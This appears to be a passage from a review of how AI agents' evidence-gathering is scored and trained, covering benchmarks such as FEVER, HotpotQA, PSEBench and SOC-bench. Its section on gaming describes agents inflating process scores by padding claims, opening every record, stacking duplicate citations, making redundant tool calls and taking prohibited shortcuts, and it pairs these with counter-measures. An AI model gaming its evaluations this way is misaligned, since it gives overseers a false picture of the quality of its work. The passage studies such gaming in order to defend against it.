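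If the model gives the top three levels probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.75) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.875. The researchers also corrected for the model's bias toward certain levels when given no evidence. When they asked the model to write down a number instead, it gave either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, which left no clear place to set a threshold. Using probabilities avoids this problem.

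The agent misdiagnosed 88 of 551 cases of seven acute conditions. Qiu and colleagues accepted the half with the highest scores and sent the other half to review. The review group contained 85 of the 88 misdiagnoses (96.59%), whereas a random half would have contained about 44. Doctors would still have had to review half of all cases, about 31% of which the agent had misdiagnosed.

The results were much worse on harder cases:

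| Patients | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the accepted half | Misdiagnoses sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions (551 cases) | 84.0% | 98.9% | 97% |
| Four abdominal conditions (599 cases) | 81.5% | 96.7% | 91% |
| Nine specialties (274 cases) | 48.2% | 55.5% | 57% |

The abdominal cases come from the dataset that Bedi and colleagues used. In the nine specialties, choosing cases by score was barely better than choosing them at random. Accuracy in the accepted half rose to 86.1% when a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted as the doctor and the small model still rated the evidence. The main problem was therefore the agent's diagnoses, which checking the evidence can't correct.

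Agents with the same evidence can reach different diagnoses by chance, which limits any score based only on the evidence. In one abdominal case, five runs obtained the same ultrasound findings for a patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder. Four made the correct diagnosis, but the first diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without the inflammation. The evidence in that run scored 0.853, high enough for the system to accept the wrong answer. *Divergent Paths* (2026) had agents repeat their final diagnoses from the same trajectories and estimated that no predictor based on the trajectory could exceed an AUC of 0.89–0.95 on that clinical test.

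A 4B model succeeded here, while Yan and colleagues' small judges added nothing measurable, but the two studies used different comparisons. A diagnosis has no equivalent of running the test on the buggy program, so the sufficiency score didn't have to improve on a visible check. Qiu and colleagues mainly compared it with other signs of confidence. The probability of the words in the diagnosis did worse than the score, with 89.8% accuracy in the accepted half. Agreement among five complete runs did as well as the score but took about five times as much computing. These comparisons don't show whether the score adds anything to easily collected facts about the run, such as whether the agent hit its limit of ten rounds, which happened in 14% of the acute cases.

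The timing of the check probably also helped. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of agents' uncertainty and found that even after 90% of a run, none reached an average AUC of 0.70 for predicting failure. The best measure reached 0.85 once the run was complete. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that a monitor used to stop bad runs early needs an AUC of roughly 0.84–0.93 within each task to be worthwhile. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50–0.55.

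A hospital can't assume that its patients resemble the 551 acute cases, so Qiu and colleagues propose a local trial before any diagnoses are accepted automatically. The hospital sets the threshold using its own past cases and switches the system on only if it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right. This requires at least 52 accepted cases, even if there are no errors. In 200 simulated trials, the system passed 98% of the time on the acute cases. It never passed on the nine specialties, even with a target of 90%, so every patient there would have gone to a doctor.

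### Finding faults and giving reasons

Incremental validity is the right test for a score used to predict which verdicts are wrong. But developers also use process scores to decide what to repair, and a score can help with that even if it adds no predictive power. As in the APTInvestBench example, two agents with the same result may need different repairs, one to how it searches and the other to how it uses what it finds. A developer can't tell which repair an agent needs from its outcome and cost alone.

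*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, offers a proof that diagnosing faults in a retrieval system requires at least as many independent measures as the system has stages. A single combined process score would therefore not be enough to diagnose faults in a system with more than one stage.

For this use, the score has to identify the right fault. Researchers measure this by step accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the probability of identifying the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Current tools are not very good at it. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces errors back through a trajectory, found the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. Counting answers within five steps of the correct one raised the second figure to 53.4%. Such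 a result can show a developer where to start reading, but it isn't reliable enough by itself to justify changing the agent.

Process scores can also help justify a decision to the person it affects. A customer who is refused a refund can ask whether the records support the refusal, and the company can't tell from the agent's accuracy rate. Checking the records is therefore worthwhile even if it never helps predict which refusals are wrong.

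A score that predicts well may still be useless to a patient who wants to challenge a diagnosis. The sufficiency score is a single number with no text attached, so a system can use it to send a patient's case to a doctor, but it doesn't show the patient which findings support the diagnosis. A list of claims matched to records would let the patient challenge specific claims, whether or not it improved AUC.

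## Combining the scores, and what happens when agents are trained on them

A team that has scored its agent's verdicts, hypotheses, evidence and claims still has to decide whether the agent is good enough to use. It can read the scores side by side, average them, or count a correct verdict only if the agent also meets certain conditions. Defect-free accuracy, from the clinical audit, is a conditional score, a type that predates AI agents. It counts a correct verdict only if the agent took no prohibited shortcut.

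### Conditional scores in FEVER and HotpotQA

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fact-checking test with 185,445 claims based on sentences from Wikipedia. A system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. To get credit for a "supported" or "refuted" label, it must also return a complete set of sentences that justifies the label. The best system in the paper labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but scored only 31.87% when the evidence requirement was applied.

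Later that year, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, reported the results of a competition among 23 teams. The winner labelled 68.21% of claims correctly and scored 64.21% under the evidence rule. Another entry had the seventh-best label accuracy, 57.32%, but came 22nd under that rule, with 22.89%, because it rarely found complete evidence.

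A system can score 33.33% under this rule by always answering "not enough information", because that label needs no evidence and a third of the test claims have it. That score would have beaten the best system in the original paper and eight of the 23 teams.

*HotpotQA* (2018) gives partial credit instead. Its questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and a model returns both an answer and the sentences that support it. The joint score multiplies the two parts:

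joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

The joint F1 combines joint precision and joint recall as an ordinary F1 does. If a model answers correctly but returns four sentences when only two of them were needed, its joint precision is 50%, its joint recall is 100% and its joint F1 is 67%. If none of its sentences is relevant, it scores zero. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of HotpotQA, points out that the joint F1 is not the product of the answer F1 and the evidence F1.

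### Three scores for one refund

The refund agent gave the correct verdict, tested 20% of the hypotheses and opened 50% of the required records. Those records supported 60% of its claims. With equal weights, its average score is (100 + 20 + 50 + 60)/4 = 57.5%. It scores zero under a rule that requires opening the decisive record, because it never opened the carrier log.

Suppose the carrier had wrongly logged the parcel as delivered. A second agent reads all four records, tests three of the five hypotheses and refuses the refund. The records support seven of its ten claims.

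| | Lucky agent | Misled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Hypotheses tested | 20% | 60% |
| Required records opened | 50% | 100% |
| Claims supported | 60% | 70% |
| **Average** | **57.5%** | **57.5%** |
| **Correct verdict and decisive record opened** | **0** | **0** |

The two agents get the same average because a lucky verdict offsets the missing evidence. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because a higher weight on the verdict rewards luck more, while a lower weight favours an agent that is thorough but wrong. The conditional score doesn't distinguish the agents either. Only the four separate scores show that one agent needs to search better and the other needs a more reliable carrier.

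Multiplying the scores, as HotpotQA does, would give the lucky agent 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6%. This makes it harder for a high score to offset a low one, but it still treats all four records as equally important.

When evaluators average each score over many cases, the averages don't show how often an agent does well on several measures in the same case. Suppose an agent gives the correct verdict in 80% of cases and opens the decisive record in 80%. It could have done both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of cases. An evaluator therefore has to check each case for both, even if the final report lists the scores separately.

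### Errors in the reference list

A strict condition magnifies mistakes in the list of required evidence. Suppose each of four required records has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of being listed by mistake, and a flawless agent opens only the records it really needs. The agent would fail 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of cases under a rule that requires all four. With equal weights, the same mistakes would lower its average by only 1.25 points.

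FEVER's lists had a different kind of gap. Ordinary annotators found 72.36% of the evidence found by experts who had no suggested time limit. After the competition, volunteers reviewed the evidence that teams had returned for 618 claims and found 308 sets that were sufficient to settle a claim but missing from the original data. They also found that 87 claims labelled "not enough information" could be settled. The organisers had favoured claims that many systems got wrong when choosing what to review, so such gaps are probably less common in the test as a whole. Still, the winner may have lost some of its four points under the evidence rule for returning good evidence that the annotators had missed.

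### Scoring designs in use

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a very strict score to a program that diagnoses security incidents from the logs of AI agents. A diagnosis counts only if it correctly identifies where the action came from, what happened, which dangerous values were involved and whether the policy allowed it, and also cites all the mandatory evidence. The program contains no language model, so the results show how a strict score behaves but not how well agents reason.

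The program met this standard in 85.8% of 120 cases. Without the evidence requirement, the figure was 90.8%, so six diagnoses failed only because they lacked the proper evidence. Overall, the program cited 96.6% of the required evidence, and 3.6% of its claims were unsupported.

Requiring every part to be correct at once lowered the score less than one might expect. Four main parts of the diagnosis were each correct in 92–97% of cases. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been correct in only about 82% of cases. The joint score without evidence was much higher because the errors tended to occur in the same cases. The human labels are a bigger concern, because the two annotators disagreed about at least one part in 17.5% of cases before a third resolved the differences, while the program failed in only 14.2%.

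*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) keeps eight scores separate. Models read 5,074 descriptions of hospital incidents and decide whether Minnesota's rules require the hospital to report them. Some descriptions omit a decisive fact, which the model can ask for. In 257 others, the facts are complete but the rules are ambiguous, so the model should pass the case to a person.

GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 90.2% of all cases, but in only 7.8% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5.5 got 66.5% of the ambiguous cases right. Ambiguous cases make up 5% of the test, so matching GPT-5.5 on them would have raised GPT-5's overall accuracy by only three points. Even GPT-5.5, with 94.6% accuracy overall, had an F1 of only 74.3% for citing the right legal basis.

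Averaging the eight scores would also change which model looks better. GPT-5 is more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy is 84.5%, but GPT-5 has the lower average (73.9% against 76.4%), mainly because Sonnet recognises ambiguity more often. A hospital might prefer either model, depending on how often its cases are ambiguous and how much harm a wrong decision does.

Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose SOC-bench, which adds and subtracts points. It is a design without model results, based on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. In one task, the agent recommends every half hour how to contain the attack:

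| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong, missing or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| Affected machines and accounts | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Reasoning and evidence | 40 | 20 | −20 |

An agent that guesses the right actions and targets but can't justify them gets 20 + 40 − 20 = 40 points. The penalty reduces the reward for guessing but doesn't remove it. Another task, worth 50 points, asks how the attackers got in and deducts 25 points for a wrong answer and 25 for insufficient evidence. A lucky guess and a well-documented wrong answer would therefore both score 25. Cai and colleagues want graders to judge only outcomes, but count the evidence in the report as an outcome.

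*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows each workflow to have its own conditions for success. For a clinical audit, the conditions could be a correct verdict and no disqualifying fault in the process. Developers keep the other scores to diagnose problems. READY then finds how much human review the agent needs to reach a required success rate, and tests the chosen policy on new cases.

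Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on the first half of the clinical cases, 72.5% and 72.8%. To reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 29.6% of Sonnet's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's, because Sonnet's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. These figures assume that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they review.

This comparison counts every correct verdict as a success, however the agent reached it. In the earlier audit, about 11% of Sonnet 5's correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. If the same were true of the verdicts accepted without review, counting only verdicts reached without a shortcut would lower the estimated success rate from 85.6% to about 79%. That would leave almost no room for sampling error, since READY requires the lower confidence limit to reach 76% too.

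### How agents can game the scores

Developers who choose or train agents by a score may get agents that score higher without investigating any better. This can happen without any intent on the agent's part, because selection favours whatever scores well. Anything the score leaves out can also get worse. *Compiled Memory* (2026) revised GPT-4o's instructions using lessons about answering HotpotQA questions. The answers improved, but the model chose supporting sentences less accurately, so the system was then told to consider both the answers and the supporting sentences.

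Each process score has a cheap way to raise it:

| Score | Cheap way to raise it | Counter-measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis coverage | List every standard explanation | Credit only hypotheses that the agent tests | A judge must decide whether each test was relevant |
| Evidence coverage | Open every record | Limit the number of records, or charge for each one | The agent may skip useful checks |
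| Citation support | Add more sources | Count only independent, relevant sources | The grader must trace each source to its origin |
| Unsupported-claim share | Write fewer or vaguer claims | Require precise answers to set questions | Somebody must write the questions and know the answers |

SOC-bench's task on encrypted files has penalties meant to prevent padding. A claim without valid evidence earns nothing and usually loses a point. Each duplicate loses half a point, and submitting far too many claims deducts more. But the penalties for wrong claims, missing evidence and duplicates are capped. Suppose an agent with a budget of 20 claims submits 100, of which 20 correctly identify every target and 80 are wrong. It earns 40 points, then loses the maximum of 8 for wrong claims and 3 for exceeding the budget, for a total of 29. An agent that submits only 15 claims, all exactly right, gets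 30. Without the cap on wrong claims, the first agent would score far below zero, but so might a reasonable agent on a difficult case.

FEVER limits padding by capping evidence at five sentences per claim, according to *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018), which describes one of the entries. A system can still pad its evidence up to that limit without penalty. The team in second place found complete evidence for 82.84% of the claims that needed it, but only 22.16% of the sentences it submitted were relevant. If one sentence is enough, a system that always submits five has a precision of at most 20%, so the team seems to have submitted most of the five sentences allowed per claim.

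Charging for every search is stricter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists a reward that shrinks with each retrieval when the answer is correct:

reward = maximum reward × (1 − retrievals used / retrievals allowed)

An agent that uses three of five permitted retrievals keeps 40% of this reward. In the refund case, the reward would discourage an agent from opening every file, but also from opening the login history to rule out a hijacked account.

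PSEBench shows why counting how often a model asks for missing information is not enough either. Llama 3.1 8B asked in 86% of the cases where a fact was missing and GPT-5.5 in 84%, so a score based only on asking would have put Llama slightly ahead. But Llama's F1 for identifying the missing fact was only 24.6%, compared with 77.3% for GPT-5.5.

Extra citations can mislead a grader even if every source supports the claim. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, several citations traced back to the same original source. Many websites copy one another, so the assistant may not have learned to do this for a higher score, but rewarding it for the number of supporting citations would encourage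 it to do so.

Vague claims need a different remedy because graders find them hard to contradict. The refund agent might write, for example, that the carrier's records "raise no concerns". SOC-bench instead requires agents to estimate when stolen data first left the network, to within five minutes, and how much left, to within 10 gigabytes. Vague answers therefore lose points, but the cut-offs are arbitrary, and an estimate that is off by 11 gigabytes gets no credit.

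### Training agents to find evidence

Training puts more pressure on a score than evaluation does, because the model makes thousands of attempts and learns from each reward. The film-trailer agent described earlier, for example, collected process rewards by making redundant tool calls. Other experiments have tried to reward evidence without causing this behavior.

In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Search-R1, a method that rewards correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks. The share of correct answers for which the model had retrieved a passage containing the answer rose slightly on average, from 75.0% to 76.9%, but it fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue.

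The researchers explain the declines with a formula. Suppose the model makes n attempts at a question, and a share p of them find the evidence. Let Δ be the accuracy of the attempts with evidence minus the accuracy of those without, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

total advantage of the attempts with evidence = n × p × (1 − p) × Δ / σ

For example, suppose three of five attempts find the evidence, but only two of those three answer correctly. The other two attempts answer correctly from memory. Δ is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 and σ is 0.4, so the total is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (−1/3)/0.4 = −1. Training therefore discourages the attempts that found evidence, as a group, because the attempts from memory were correct more often.

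Liu and colleagues' method assigns credit separately to searching and answering. If a search finds the evidence but the final answer is wrong, the search gets less of the blame and the answer gets more. If the model answers correctly without retrieving evidence that was available, it gets slightly less credit. The adjustment changes the usual training signal by at most 10%, and training collapsed when the researchers removed this limit. These are the average results for Qwen2.5-3B:

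| | Before training | Answer rewards only | With evidence credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 14.0% | 37.4% | 43.1% |
| Runs that retrieved a passage containing the answer | 43.0% | 45.8% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy in those runs, with lenient matching | 55.3% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Share of correct answers with such a passage | 75.0% | 76.9% | 93.4% |

The model found evidence much more often but was no better at using it. Accuracy also rose from 46.3% to 52.6% for a larger model. GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to individual steps, reached 42.1% with the smaller model, so rewarding evidence may not be the only way to get such a gain.

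It is less certain that the answers became sounder. A passage counts as evidence if it contains the text of the correct answer, and training uses the same test. But a page can mention Paris without supporting the claim that somebody was born there. A stricter reward, also listed in the survey, has a model answer the question from the retrieved evidence and scores that answer. This would reject many irrelevant mentions, although the model might still fill gaps in the evidence from memory.

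Zhao and colleagues used a separate judge to measure the effect of their training. They built a reward model that checks up to six things in order, such as whether an answer cites a relevant source, whether its sources are independent, and whether it notices conflicting evidence. An answer's label is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. They used only this reward to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from documents already retrieved.

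Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not supplied the reward, then graded the answers. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. These grades are better evidence of improved grounding than the reward model's own scores would be, although Gemini applied the same checks. They don't show that the answers became more accurate, because neither the reward nor the grades measured factual correctness.

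The researchers also propose a check for inflated grades. If all the support in the documents comes from one original source, an honest answer should get a grade of at most 3. A higher grade means that the judge made a mistake or that the model learned to present copies of that source as independent confirmation.

*Search-G1* (2026) comes closer to testing both accuracy and soundness. It rewards a model for searching when it needs to and for relying on the evidence it finds. The researchers recalibrate the reward during training because a fixed one becomes outdated as the model changes. On four question-answering benchmarks, the trained models had competitive accuracy, made fewer searches than the other search agents and depended more on the evidence, which the researchers tested by altering it. But the researchers also use interventions to calibrate the reward, so this test is not fully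 separate from the training.

A shop that trained its refund agent to open the carrier log could better test whether the agent uses what the log says by keeping altered logs out of training and saving them for the test. If the agent had learned only to open the file, its decision would stay the same when the log was altered to show a signed delivery.
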